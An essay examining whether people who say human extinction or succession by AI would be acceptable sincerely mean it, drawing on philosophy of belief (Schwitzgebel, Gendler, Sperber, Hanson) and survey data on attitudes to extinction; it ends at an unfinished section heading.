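# Do people who say human extinction from AI would be acceptable mean it?

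## The statement and the possible explanations for it

Some members of the public, and some prominent people in artificial intelligence, say that it would be acceptable or even good if AI caused human extinction. Psychologists and pollsters can help answer whether these people mean it, because they know a good deal about why people say things they would not stand by. But few of their experiments have dealt with extinction caused by AI.

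People talked about extinction in this way well before the current AI boom. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on the dangers of AI, described people who would not think of harming a child but who, on hearing of an existential risk (roughly, one that threatens humanity's survival), reply, "Well, maybe the human species doesn't really deserve to survive." The same sentence appears in a draft he dated 31 August 2006. He was writing about existential risks of every kind, not AI in particular.

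The published wording is softer than a summary makes it sound. "Maybe" and "really" are both hedges, and the claim is about what humanity deserves. A person can think a reckless driver deserved to crash and still wish the crash had not happened. Similarly, someone who thinks humanity has forfeited its claim to survive may still think its extinction would be a calamity.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. The extinction of humanity would include the deaths of one's family and friends and everyone in one's city. He wrote that people who would be outraged at a proposal to wipe out Britain discuss human extinction calmly because they associate the phrase with novels and philosophy books. This may be right, but he offered it as "only an anecdotal observation of mine". He reported no interviews or counts, and he added that there was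 not yet an experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk, though there should be.

### What "acceptable" can mean

"AI replacing humanity" tends to refer to one of two futures. One is human extinction. The other is AI succession, in which AI systems take the place of humans as the main intelligent beings, whether or not the people alive at the time die. A successionist thinks that succession would be good. The roboticist Hans Moravec cheerfully predicted it in 1989, in an article that Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes.

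Human extinction and replacement by a successor could each happen without the other. Machines might kill everybody and then break down, leaving no successor. Or people might live comfortably for thousands of years while machines made every important decision. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella hopes for a "worthy successor", an intelligence that you would gladly see determine the future of life in place of humanity, according to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Someone could agree with that without having considered whether anyone would die.

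The word "acceptable" is looser still. It can carry at least four meanings, and a speaker might put them like this:

- Good: "The world would be better with AI in our place."
- Not bad: "If humans died out and the machines carried on, it wouldn't much matter."
- Permissible: "It would be a sad end, but nobody would do wrong by building the machines that brought it about."
- A risk worth running: "It would be the worst thing that ever happened, and I'd still take a one-in-twenty chance of it to cure every disease."

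Stated acceptance covers all four, but they commit the speaker to different things. Anyone who thinks extinction would be good must also think it would not be bad, but someone can think it would not be bad without thinking it would be good. "Good" and "not bad" describe an outcome, while "permissible" describes an action and so depends on who acts and how. A successionist could think a world of machine minds would be better than ours and still hold that no company may force it on people who refuse. As an example from outside AI, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement among groups that have openly called extinction a positive outcome. The word "Voluntary" in the movement's name concerns permissibility.

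The explanation that extinction is a risk worth running differs from the others because the speaker normally thinks extinction would be bad. Otherwise there would be little to call a risk. Accepting the risk limits how bad the speaker can think extinction is, but the limit can be high. Let *B* be the value of the good outcome and *L* the loss from extinction, both measured against a world without the technology. Someone who goes by expected value and accepts a 5% chance of extinction for a 95% chance of the good outcome must think that 0.95*B* is at least 0.05*L*, so *L* can be up to nineteen times *B*.

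### Five explanations

Psychological distance is how far an event seems from oneself in the here and now, whether in time, space, social closeness or likelihood. According to construal-level theory, greater distance makes people think more abstractly, which changes their judgments and choices.

The economist Robin Hanson draws a similar contrast between near mode, in which people think concretely and practically about close things, and far mode, in which they think abstractly and idealistically about distant ones.

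Suppose Marta, a bookkeeper with two teenage sons, is filling in an online survey and ticks "agree" beside the statement "It would be acceptable if AI replaced humanity." There are at least five possible explanations for her answer.

She may believe it. Perhaps she has decided that conscious experience is what matters, whoever has it, and she expects machines to have more of it than people do. In that case her attitude is sincere, meaning that it is stable, survives rewording and concrete description, and guides her reasoning and choices. She would give the same answer next month, and also if the statement mentioned her sons.

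Some people argue for succession at length. *Alignment and succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, presents opponents with a dilemma. If every being should simply pursue its own desires, then AI researchers will build powerful AI, the AI will take over, and succession will happen anyway. If instead some principle determines what is valuable, that principle might favour replacing humans. The first half is weak because predicting an outcome is different from approving of it, but the second is a serious challenge to anyone who holds such a principle. The essay also acknowledges that many versions of succession would be plainly bad, and urges careful thought before any irreversible change. Someone who draws these distinctions has at least spent time on the question.

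Marta could also have ticked the same box because extinction feels distant to her. She reads "humanity" and thinks of a species in a textbook, and she reads "replaced" and thinks of a date some centuries away. She isn't thinking of her sons. If someone asked her about their deaths in 2031, she would be appalled, and might not see at first what the question had to do with the survey. Yudkowsky thought he was seeing something close to this.

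The respondent may also have given what survey researchers call a careless answer, agreeing without reading the statement. It was the thirty-fourth of sixty, and she may have been ticking "agree" down the whole page to get the voucher at the end. In that case, she would have agreed just as readily that AI must never replace humanity.

Perhaps she understood the statement but used her answer to say something else. The evening news had been about a massacre, and "agree" was the closest option to "people are dreadful". This is an expressive answer, chosen to show a mood, a loyalty or an identity. In the technology industry, people may want to show nerve. Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview about attitudes in Silicon Valley, describes "vice signalling" there, with "doomer" as the lowest-status label and founders gaining standing from slogans about replacing all human labour. Someone in those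 circles has a reason to sound relaxed about extinction whatever she thinks of it.

Finally, Marta may have answered a different question. She may have taken "replaced" to mean replaced at work, pictured software doing the bookkeeping, and found that she could live with it. In that case she was attentive and honest, but her answer would not be evidence of what she thinks about extinction. Experts have the same difficulty. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in a survey on AI risk and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey's scenarios left unclear what the hypothetical AI could do and when. Respondents have to fill such gaps themselves, and they will not all do so in the same way.

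Several of these explanations can be true of Marta at once. She might have been half attentive, sour about the news and thinking of a textbook species, with each pushing her a little towards "agree". Conviction and distance can also go together, since a person may form a view in far mode and keep it after considering the details up close. The mixture will differ between respondents, so it is usually more useful to ask how much of a percentage would remain without conviction, and how much without distance, than to ask which of the two explains it. A verbal endorsement is an agreement in words that has few or none of the marks of a sincere attitude. Distance, carelessness and self-expression all tend to produce verbal endorsements, while a different reading of the statement produces a sincere answer on another subject.

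*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, another forum essay, proposes what looks like a sixth explanation. It argues that people who build AI while knowing the arguments that it is dangerous feel an uncomfortable tension, which they can relieve by adopting an ideology that presents humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. The essay supports this with quotations from advocates but has no measurements, so how often it happens is unknown. Even if it happens often, it explains where a conviction comes from, and a belief adopted for comfort can still be stable and direct decades of work.

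One reader of that essay objected that it is bad form to speculate about opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. The objection applies to the whole subject. Yudkowsky had given much the same warning in the chapter with the remark about deserving to survive, where he said that a person's psychology hardly matters if they have made no factual errors. Showing that Marta ticked the box out of irritation does not show that extinction would be bad. That takes an ethical argument, and a successionist who has offered one deserves a reply to it.

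### Judging extinction likely and judging it acceptable

In September 2026 millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the online panic that followed. The estimates, 10% or 20% and sometimes far more, are forecasts, and a researcher can make one without being in favour of the outcome.

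The best-known surveys of AI researchers are about likelihood too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In the next round, from December 2024, the median on the general question was 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Respondents did not have to say in either round whether they would mind such an outcome. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, which people could survive, so the answers are not forecasts of extinction alone.

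Another item in the series labels extinction as bad in its answer options. Respondents divide their probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, the worst of which is "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", according to the full text in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). A successionist who expects extinction can record this only by calling it extremely bad, or at least extremely bad for humanity, which he may well accept while thinking it good overall.

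Some of the other questions come closer to measuring acceptance but still don't measure it. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserve, but they note that a respondent may be concerned because a scenario is disastrous or because it is likely, and the answers don't show which. They also asked what speed of AI progress would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. In the latest round, roughly a third chose faster and a third slower, according to Portfolio. More than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. These answers about speed are preferences about policy. A researcher who wants faster progress may think extinction is improbable, or that delay makes it more probable. He has accepted something only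 if he thinks the danger is real and the benefits justify it, and even then he has accepted a risk of extinction rather than extinction itself.

People who judge extinction likely and seem unbothered can also be mistaken for people who find it acceptable. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) is based on a poll in which a quarter of American voters called extinction from AI likely but did not name AI as one of their two top issues. The "don't care" in the title is an inference, since people can care about an issue they rank third.

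*Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a set of five studies in the United States and China on extinction in general, found this pattern. Participants wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction, but thought its probability would have to reach about 30% before prevention became the highest priority. This does not fully resolve the puzzle in the poll, because a voter who calls extinction "likely" presumably means more than 30%. Perhaps these voters hold a different standard, or perhaps "likely" was itself a verbal endorsement that they did not really believe.

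### Why the answer matters

Suppose a poll finds that one respondent in ten agrees with Marta's statement. If most of them mean it, part of the public supports human extinction, and politicians and AI companies will encounter that view again. If most answered carelessly, the figure is a product of the questionnaire and doesn't measure support for extinction. If most thought the statement was about jobs, the poll shows some public tolerance for automation, and a newspaper that reports support for extinction has misinformed its readers about what other people believe.

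The beliefs of people who build AI may matter more because of their influence, even if few of them would accept extinction. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that few people think humans should get out of AI's way, but that those who do are "in stations of great influence". The guest in Qureshi's interview argues that so few people can build frontier systems that their private beliefs affect decisions for everyone. Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a symposium on succession, though their attendance doesn't show that they support it.

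AI developers who sincerely think human extinction would be good have less reason to spend money and time preventing it, and a regulator would want to know that. Those who are thinking about extinction only in the abstract might change their minds if it were described concretely. Those who call it good to gain status may never act on that claim, but they can still make colleagues who listen to them embarrassed to be cautious.

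## What it takes to hold the view and not only say it

Someone who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin will say so when the subject comes up, but will also skate warily, warn other skaters and imagine somebody falling through. Gilbert Ryle gave this example in 1949, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses it in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* to show that believing something involves much more than saying it. Likewise, if someone really thinks human extinction would be acceptable, there should be signs of it besides their saying so.

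### Five marks of a sincere attitude

The most basic sign that someone holds the view is that it lasts. As Schwitzgebel points out, nobody stops believing something by falling asleep or thinking about lunch. If Marta, the bookkeeper who ticked "agree", ticks "disagree" a fortnight later and has learned nothing in between, her first answer probably reflected a mood or a guess. But a man can also say "good riddance to us" at dinner parties for twenty years only because it gets a laugh. And a changed answer is evidence of insincerity only when nothing happened to justify the change, since people who change their minds after hearing a good argument may have been sincere both times.

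Someone who holds the view should also give the same answer when the question is reworded, since a belief is about a state of affairs and not a sentence. If they think it would not be bad if "the human species came to an end", they should say the same about a future in which "the last human being has died". But two wordings seldom mean exactly the same thing. A person who accepts AI succession and rejects human extinction may have noticed that succession can leave everybody alive. Words can also set off reactions that have little to do with belief. In *Alief and Belief* (2007), the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler describes an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin in which people watched sugar being poured into two bottles, then labelled one "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide" themselves. They were reluctant to eat from the second bottle, though they knew it contained sugar. The word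 "extinction" could have a similar effect on a successionist who doesn't object to extinction itself.

Yudkowsky suspects that people who discuss extinction calmly have accepted only the phrase. One way to check is to describe extinction to them concretely. If they recoil at the details, he may be right about them. But people also recoil from things they are right to accept. A detailed account of a hip operation, including the saw, will make many patients feel ill, even though they should still have the operation.

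Others pass this test too easily. In *Beware Detached Detail*, Hanson warns that vivid detail may have no connection with any decision the person has to make. He says little girls can imagine their weddings vividly without much regard to the weddings they have seen. A science-fiction reader can describe the last human village and the machines tending its graves, but he has never had to base a decision on those details.

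Sincere attitudes are usually connected to other things the person thinks. If Marta accepts extinction because conscious experience is what matters, she should care a great deal whether the machines are conscious, and should stop accepting it if they turn out not to be. But being able to give fluent reasons for a view is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. Schwitzgebel, citing psychologists such as Richard Nisbett, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Haidt, writes that reasons are often "only window-dressing" for judgments that people reach in other ways. A clever person can give reasons for almost anything, and plenty of people have sincere convictions, about cruelty for instance, that they could not defend in a seminar.

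Finally, a sincere attitude should influence what a person does, even when acting on it requires some sacrifice. In *Toward Honest Ideals*, Hanson lists many conditions that make people more likely to favour their ideals, including when the act requires little sacrifice, when nobody is likely to check their talk against their later conduct, and when the people watching can reward them. Making a real sacrifice rules out the first of these conditions, but there may still be an audience to reward it. In *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*, Hanson also grants that people will make real sacrifices to fit their image of themselves when that image matters enough to them. An engineer who turns down a well-paid job to work on a "worthy successor" may do so because he believes in it or because he wants to be the sort of person who would.

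Inaction is even harder to interpret. Schwitzgebel allows that excusing conditions can keep a person from acting on a belief. A man who knows the ice is thin may fail to warn the other skaters because he can't see them, or because he would enjoy watching them fall in. Marta can't hasten or prevent extinction, so her failure to do either is little evidence of what she believes. Her stated view also affects what we should expect her to do. If she thinks extinction would be good, she has a reason to help it along. If she thinks only that it would not be bad, she has no reason to act, and the most anyone could expect is that she won't give money to save the species for its own sake. If she considers it a risk worth running, she should be willing to live with the technology, and might also pay for safety research. We do have to limit the excuses we accept, because with enough of them we could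 credit anybody with any belief.

### A seminar and a daughter

People often have some of these marks and lack others. Suppose Tomas teaches philosophy and has a six-year-old daughter, Ida. In a seminar on population ethics, he says it would be fine if humans died out and conscious machines carried on, and by "fine" he means not bad. He has said so for years, in various words, and he argues that what matters is how much good experience there is, whoever has it. A student asks whether he would say the same if Ida were among the dead. Tomas is horrified, calls the question grotesque, and sleeps badly that night.

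Schwitzgebel describes a similar character, Kaipeng, who has been reading the Stoics and judges, repeatedly and sincerely, that death is not bad. But Kaipeng trembles on the battlefield, and not just because he expects pain, and when a good person dies his regret is not only for the friends she leaves behind. In his blog post *How In-Between Cases of Belief Differ* (2015), Schwitzgebel says that to believe something is to be disposed "to act and react, internally and externally", as a typical believer would, other things being equal. These dispositions include feelings and inferences as well as behaviour, as he stresses in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*. A person can have some of them without the rest, and then it is not quite right to say either that he believes the thing or that he doesn't. Schwitzgebel calls this in-between believing and compares it to the case of a woman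 who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. A careful friend would mention that exception rather than call her simply honest or simply dishonest.

On this account, Tomas is somewhere between believing and not believing that extinction would not be bad. A colleague who wants to know which side he will take in a debate can fairly say that he believes it, but saying so would mislead his wife if she were wondering whether he cares if the human race survives. How far he falls short of full belief depends on how many of his reactions conflict with what he says. Schwitzgebel does not doubt that a man trembling on a high glass floor believes it will hold, because the man's fear is a narrow and arguably excusable exception. If the mention of Ida is the only thing that upsets Tomas, his case is similar. But if he also mourns when a language loses its last speaker, and is relieved to read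 that an asteroid will miss the Earth in 2300, he reacts in many ways like someone who thinks extinction would be bad.

Schwitzgebel says in the 2015 post that his own account makes it hard to explain what has gone wrong in many such cases. Tomas seems to have made a mistake somewhere, whereas a person who is halfway between shy and bold has not.

Gendler would explain Tomas's horror without questioning his belief. She introduces the term "alief" for a cluster of associations, typically a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, triggered by something in a person's surroundings or thoughts. Visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the canyon floor, believe that it will hold, or they would not step onto it, but they alieve that they are in danger. She says in a footnote that these are not cases of in-between belief, since the visitors have no doubt about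 the glass. For Tomas, the student's question brought up an image of Ida dead, terror, and an urge to go and find her, but it did not change his opinion about extinction.

Gendler's account doesn't fit Tomas perfectly. She judges what the visitors believe by how they would bet, what they infer and how they behave overall, and all of these indicate that they believe the walkway is safe. Tomas's overall behaviour may not match what he said in the seminar. Horror at a death might also be evidence about whether the death is bad, whereas vertigo is no evidence about the strength of glass. And alief could explain the seminar answer as easily as the horror. If "extinction" brings to mind novels and philosophy books, as Yudkowsky suspected, then association produced the calm too. Schwitzgebel objects more generally that Gendler separates reason from habit too cleanly, since habits often adjust to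 evidence and considered opinions often don't.

On Dan Sperber's account, both of Tomas's responses could express beliefs, but of different kinds. Sperber writes in *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing* that people experience an intuitive belief as plain knowledge of fact, generally without being aware of reasons for it. A reflective belief depends on other beliefs, which either describe its source as reliable or give an explicit argument for it (Sperber 1997, *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*). If Tomas has any intuitive beliefs about value, one of them is that Ida's death would be terrible. His belief that extinction would not be bad is reflective, because it rests on his argument about experience. A student who adopts the view because Tomas seems clever also holds it reflectively, on trust.

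We can test this by asking what Tomas would do if someone convinced him that the argument fails. He ought to give up the conclusion. If he kept it and looked for a new argument instead, the old one was not his reason for believing it.

Tomas may not have had an attitude to extinction before anyone asked him. In experiments that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people considered pairs of gambles with similar average winnings, one offering a very good chance of a small prize and the other a modest chance of a larger one. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. They seem to have focused on the odds when choosing and on the size of the prize when pricing. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever the question brings to mind, rather than recalling one they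 already had.

On this view, Tomas made up one answer when the seminar had him thinking about totals of well-being, and another when the student brought up Ida. He wasn't lying either time, but he wasn't reporting a view he already held. This explanation seems likelier for Marta, who may never have considered the matter before item thirty-four, than for Tomas, who has been repeating himself for years. It isn't at all believable as an account of his love for Ida. But it may well describe the first time he said that extinction would be fine, and an answer made up on the spot can become a settled view if the person keeps defending it.

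### Which answer is theirs?

Tomas accepts extinction when he considers it from a distance but rejects it up close. Hanson favours the near answer because near and far thinking serve different purposes. He argues in *A Tale Of Two Tradeoffs* that minds have to make good decisions and also make a good impression, and that these aims compete. A person's opinions about the distant future have few consequences for him, but other people judge him by them, so his far thinking can serve his image. His near thinking has to guide practical actions, such as crossing the road. In *Beware Detached Detail*, Hanson concludes that we should look more to our near thoughts to judge our own sincerity. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* offers philosophical support for the near answer by proposing that we tie belief to action rather than to what people consciously affirm.

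Far thinking also leaves out practicalities. In *Beware Far Values*, Hanson says that people balance their values against practicalities fairly well when they choose lunch or hit the snooze button. On national policy or the distant future, they base their opinion on a value that seems to settle the matter. He sees no good reason why values should matter so much more in the distant cases, and infers that people give them too much weight when they think in far mode. Tomas reasons this way. He starts from the value of experience and leaves out how anyone would establish that the machines had any, how eight billion people would die, and whether they had agreed to it.

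Hanson also writes in *Doubting My Far Mind* that he can't trust his own far mind to tell him what he wants, and that almost any simple description of what we want our descendants to be "seems crazy" because counter-examples are so easy to find. That counts equally against a simple formula in favour of machine successors and the formula that humans must continue for ever.

The argument from image doesn't fit extinction very well, though. It predicts that people will say admirable things from a distance, but most audiences don't admire indifference to the human species. It applies only to audiences that do, such as a seminar that prizes following an argument to its end, or the founders Qureshi describes. Near judgments also don't guide every action that matters. Tomas's horror guides how he treats Ida, but an engineer deciding whether to train a larger model is looking at budgets and test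 results, and extinction is as remote to him as it was in the seminar room. If his opinion of extinction affects the decision at all, it will probably be the opinion he holds from a distance.

Those who prefer the far answer can point out that closeness distorts judgment. Courts, for example, do not let a judge try her own daughter. Commenters on *Beware Far Values* made similar points. One objected that Hanson's near choices were all trivial, and that people easily neglect their values when they are offered a bribe or have a chance to join in bullying. Another thought people were more selfish in near mode and more concerned with others in far mode. He also found people more receptive in far mode to his ideas on population ethics, the subject of Tomas's seminar, and thought they had no sound practical reasons for rejecting those ideas in near mode.

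Hanson himself offers some support for this side. In *Far Idealism Puzzles*, he quotes psychologists who found that people are more likely to judge and behave in line with their values when they think abstractly. He also notes that people help more when they picture one particular person in need than when they picture a large group. Tomas feels more for Ida than for eight billion strangers, but an impartial judge could hardly think she outweighs them.

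But being distant is different from being impartial, since an impartial judge still hears the evidence. Tomas's far answer treats everybody alike partly because he hasn't pictured anyone in particular. An impartial judgment would give every child the weight he gives Ida, and it is far from obvious that such a judgment would favour extinction. Choosing between the near and far answers can also be circular. Hanson remarks in *Near-Far Summary* that people are more idealistic in far mode, so their ideals favour far thinking over near. Anyone who considers in general terms which answer deserves more respect is therefore likely to pick the far one.

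In *A Tale Of Two Tradeoffs*, Hanson asks which is our "true" thinking and answers, "Perhaps neither." He says we may contain a contradiction that we don't want to admit, and in *Toward Honest Ideals* he adds that we underestimate how much our wants depend on context. The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom similarly thinks that in some mixed cases the belief itself shifts with the context. Schwitzgebel replies that we then can't say what a person believes when neither context applies, such as while mowing the lawn. One reader of *Resolving Your Hypocrisy* wrote more firmly that his ideals are still the ones he chose, even if his mind doesn't work as he wishes, and that he now has to enforce them. If that is right, the far answer is Tomas's own as long as he stands by it, just as a smoker's resolution to quit is still hers on the days she smokes.

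Why we are asking also matters. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel recommends choosing between accounts of belief on practical grounds when plausible criteria conflict. A regulator wants to know which answer someone will act on, while a philosopher replying to Tomas needs to know which answer Tomas is prepared to defend.

### What a change of answer shows

If people answer differently about near and far versions of an event, that alone does not show that the far answer was insincere. The gap would look the same whether the far answer was too calm or the near one too agitated. Juliet, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but expects less of the black students in front of her. In her case, the near judgments are wrong. Schwitzgebel thinks she does not fully believe in equality, but he does not accuse her of lying about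 it.

Tomas isn't lying either, since he says what he judges to be true, and Schwitzgebel leaves open whether a sincere assertion requires belief. But Tomas may still lack some marks of a sincere attitude.

His two answers may not conflict. A father can think a lottery is the fair way to allocate a scarce kidney and still be desperate when his daughter loses. Tomas can likewise believe that the world would be no worse for human extinction and that living through it would be the worst thing that could happen to him. The student also changed more than the distance in time. Tomas may have had in mind a future in which people gradually stop having children and the last of them die old, not one in which Ida dies at six. To test the effect of distance alone, the student would have had to describe the same deaths both times and change only the date, say from 2531 to 2031.

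Tomas's response after considering both answers together is more informative. He might say, "I hadn't thought of it as people dying. No, it wouldn't be fine." That would make his statement in the seminar a verbal endorsement. Or he might say that it would be dreadful, that he would fight to prevent it for Ida's sake, and that he still can't see why a world of happy machines would be worse. That would be good evidence that he holds the view, but not conclusive, because he has defended it in front of students for years and has a reputation to protect. Marta has no such reputation, so she would find it easier to take back her tick.

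## What surveys ask, and how many people accept extinction

Marta is invented, but psychologists have asked real people similar questions. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and Chinese whether human extinction would be good, bad or neither. The same five studies circulated earlier as *Beliefs about the end of humanity*. They cover extinction from any cause, so they show how many people accept extinction in general, but not how many would accept it from AI.

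### Good, bad or neither

In March 2024 the team asked 251 Americans whether it would be "good or bad if humanity went extinct" in the next 100 years. A note in brackets explained that this meant "no human being will ever live anymore". Respondents could answer "good", "neither good nor bad" or "bad". Two earlier samples, one American and one Chinese, had chosen from the same three answers.

| Sample | Good | Neither | Bad | 95% interval for "good" |
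|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, July 2022 (185 people) | 6.5% | 24.9% | 68.6% | 4% to 11% |
| China, February 2023 (143 people) | 9.1% | 21.0% | 69.9% | 5% to 15% |
| United States, March 2024 (251 people) | 6.8% | 27.1% | 66.1% | 4% to 11% |

Only 12 of the 185 people in one sample (6.5%) chose "good", as did 13 and 17 people in the other two. The intervals in the last column show how much each percentage could have varied by chance, depending on who took part. They overlap so much that the results give no reason to think extinction is more popular in China than in the United States.

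The intervals are also calculated as if the participants were a random sample, which they were not. The Americans came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and the Chinese from Lucid, an online survey platform. The intervals also don't account for careless answers, which can greatly distort a small percentage. Coleman and colleagues dropped 59 of their 202 Chinese recruits for failing an attention check, and some careless people may have passed it.

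"Neither" was a much more common answer than "good" and is harder to interpret. Some people might choose it because they think nothing of value would be lost. Others might think extinction would be very good for forests and very bad for people, and that the two roughly cancel out. The 2024 study had no "don't know" option, so people who had no idea probably chose "neither" too, without accepting extinction.

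The 2024 participants then rated how bad extinction would be, from 1 (not bad at all) to 7 (extremely bad). Of these, 185 people (73.7%) gave a rating above the midpoint, but only 166 had called extinction bad in the previous question. So at least 19 of the 85 people (more than a fifth) who had declined to call it bad, and so seemed to accept it, did not keep to that answer when the question changed slightly. The words "how bad" may have influenced them, or they may have reconsidered.

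About 7% of the participants in the three samples therefore said extinction would be good, and up to a third said it would not be bad. The team did not ask whether it would be permissible to cause extinction, or whether any benefit would justify risking it.

In an older study, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad or not bad, with no middle option, and 143 of them (78%) said bad. That is about eleven percentage points more than in the two American samples above, too large a difference to attribute to chance. The studies differ in several ways, but the most likely explanation is that some people who would say "bad" if they had only two choices say "neither" when it is offered.

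Schubert and colleagues also found that people who expected a worse future considered extinction less bad, with a correlation of 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Pessimists in general, and people who doubted that an extra happy person makes the world better, also considered extinction somewhat less bad. Anyone who expects the coming centuries to be miserable has less reason to regret missing them. This suggests that the answers were connected to people's other opinions, as we would expect if they were sincere. But someone in a bad mood might answer both questions gloomily without connecting them.

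### Going extinct and being extinct

Philosophers who write about extinction distinguish between going extinct, which is the process by which the last people come to die, and being extinct, which is the state of the world afterwards.

Some people think extinction can be bad only because of how it happens, through the pain it causes and the lives it cuts short. They would see nothing to regret if everyone freely decided not to have children and the last generation died of old age. Others think a world without people would be a further loss, however peacefully it came about, because it would contain no more science, music or friendship. A few think such a world would be better than ours, though most of them would still condemn killing anybody to bring it about.

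Suppose a survey asks whether human extinction would be good, bad or neither. Marta pictures a nursing home a century from now, where machines look after the last few residents until they die in their sleep, and she answers "neither". Her neighbour Piotr pictures an engineered plague that kills his children within a week, and he answers "bad". Both may think that extinction is exactly as bad as the dying it involves, in which case each would have given the other's answer if they had pictured the other's ending. To find out whether they disagree about humanity being extinct, a pollster would have to describe the same kind of ending to both.

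Coleman and colleagues asked participants what they had imagined. About half had assumed a sudden end and half a gradual one, but most had assumed a catastrophe that killed everyone alive and involved a great deal of suffering. A peaceful ending doesn't fit the question very well, because for the last human to die of old age within 100 years of 2024, people all over the world would have to stop having children by about the 2030s.

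Participants thought extinction would be worse if it was painful, but on average they thought it would be bad even if it was painless. When they rated a list of possible reasons why it would be bad, they gave the most weight to the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. These reasons cover both going extinct and being extinct, since the pain is part of going extinct and the loss of progress would last for as long as the world stayed empty. Some participants may have endorsed reasons on the list that they would never have thought of themselves.

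These results describe the average participant, who thought extinction was bad. They don't show what the people who answered "neither" had in mind. Some of them may have pictured Marta's nursing home, and if so, we can't infer from their answers what they would think of a plague or an AI that killed everyone.

### Worst, but not uniquely bad

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the largest difference between the first two. He himself thought the difference between the last two was larger, because only extinction rules out all later generations.

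Schubert and colleagues put a version of this to 1,251 people in Britain. Participants in the control group ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% worst were then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Only 23% chose the second difference, which the researchers counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad", so Parfit was right about what most people think.

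Four other groups each saw a different version. In the animals condition, the catastrophe killed zebras. In the sterilization condition, nobody died but 80% or 100% of people became unable to have children. In the salience condition, participants saw the original catastrophes with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but not from losing everyone. In the utopia condition, participants were told that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The team then repeated the experiment in the United States.

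| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | Found extinction uniquely bad, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% |
| Animals | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% |
| Salience | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people in the control group were thinking mainly of the victims. If the victims are zebras, or if nobody dies, people give less weight to the immediate harm and more to the loss of the species. The sterilization result is the weakest support for this, because the difference among American participants was small enough to be due to chance.

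The effect of the reminder is the most useful result for interpreting polls. The reminder more than doubled the British share, from 23% to 50%, although the catastrophes were the same. A few participants may have learned from it that recovery was possible, but they could have worked out most of its content themselves and just hadn't been thinking about it. The further rise to 77% in the utopia condition is less surprising, since those participants had new information about what humanity would lose, and it is reasonable to regret losing a wonderful future more than an ordinary one.

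A few sentences before a question can change the answers of a quarter of the people who read them. The researchers doubt that the unprompted answers were people's well-considered views. They found that people who did better on a test of resisting their first thought were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. All their prompts drew attention to what humanity would lose. They did not test prompts that might make extinction seem more acceptable, such as a paragraph on factory farming or on happy machines that would outlive us. Since a short reminder can change people's answers, the evening news may be able to make Marta more accepting of extinction.

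The 77% of the British control group who did not find extinction uniquely bad should not be counted as accepting it, because all of them had ranked it as the worst of the three outcomes. The bar for finding extinction uniquely bad is also very high. Suppose that a catastrophe gets worse in proportion to the number of people it kills, and let *d* be the badness of killing a fifth of humanity. The difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead is then 4*d*, and the difference between 80% and 100% dead is *d* + *F*, where *F* is the badness of there being no future generations. Extinction therefore counts as uniquely bad only if *F* is more than 3*d*. Someone who thought that losing the future was as bad as killing half of the people now alive (2.5*d*) would still not count as finding extinction uniquely bad.

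If anyone in these experiments accepted extinction, they are more likely to be among the people who ranked the outcomes in some other order and so were never asked the question about differences. In the British control group, 44 of 257 people ranked them differently, as did 34 of 99 University of Oxford students in a smaller version of the experiment. Some of them may have misunderstood the task, and others may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive in a ruined world.

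The Oxford students' answers suggest that the survivors' prospects did matter. When the survivors could expect a utopia, only 15 of 97 students gave an unexpected order. Students who couldn't follow the instructions should have been about equally common in both groups, unless the longer description made them read more carefully. Even if some students did prefer extinction to near-extinction, they had only judged it the less bad of two disasters.

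### A low place on the list

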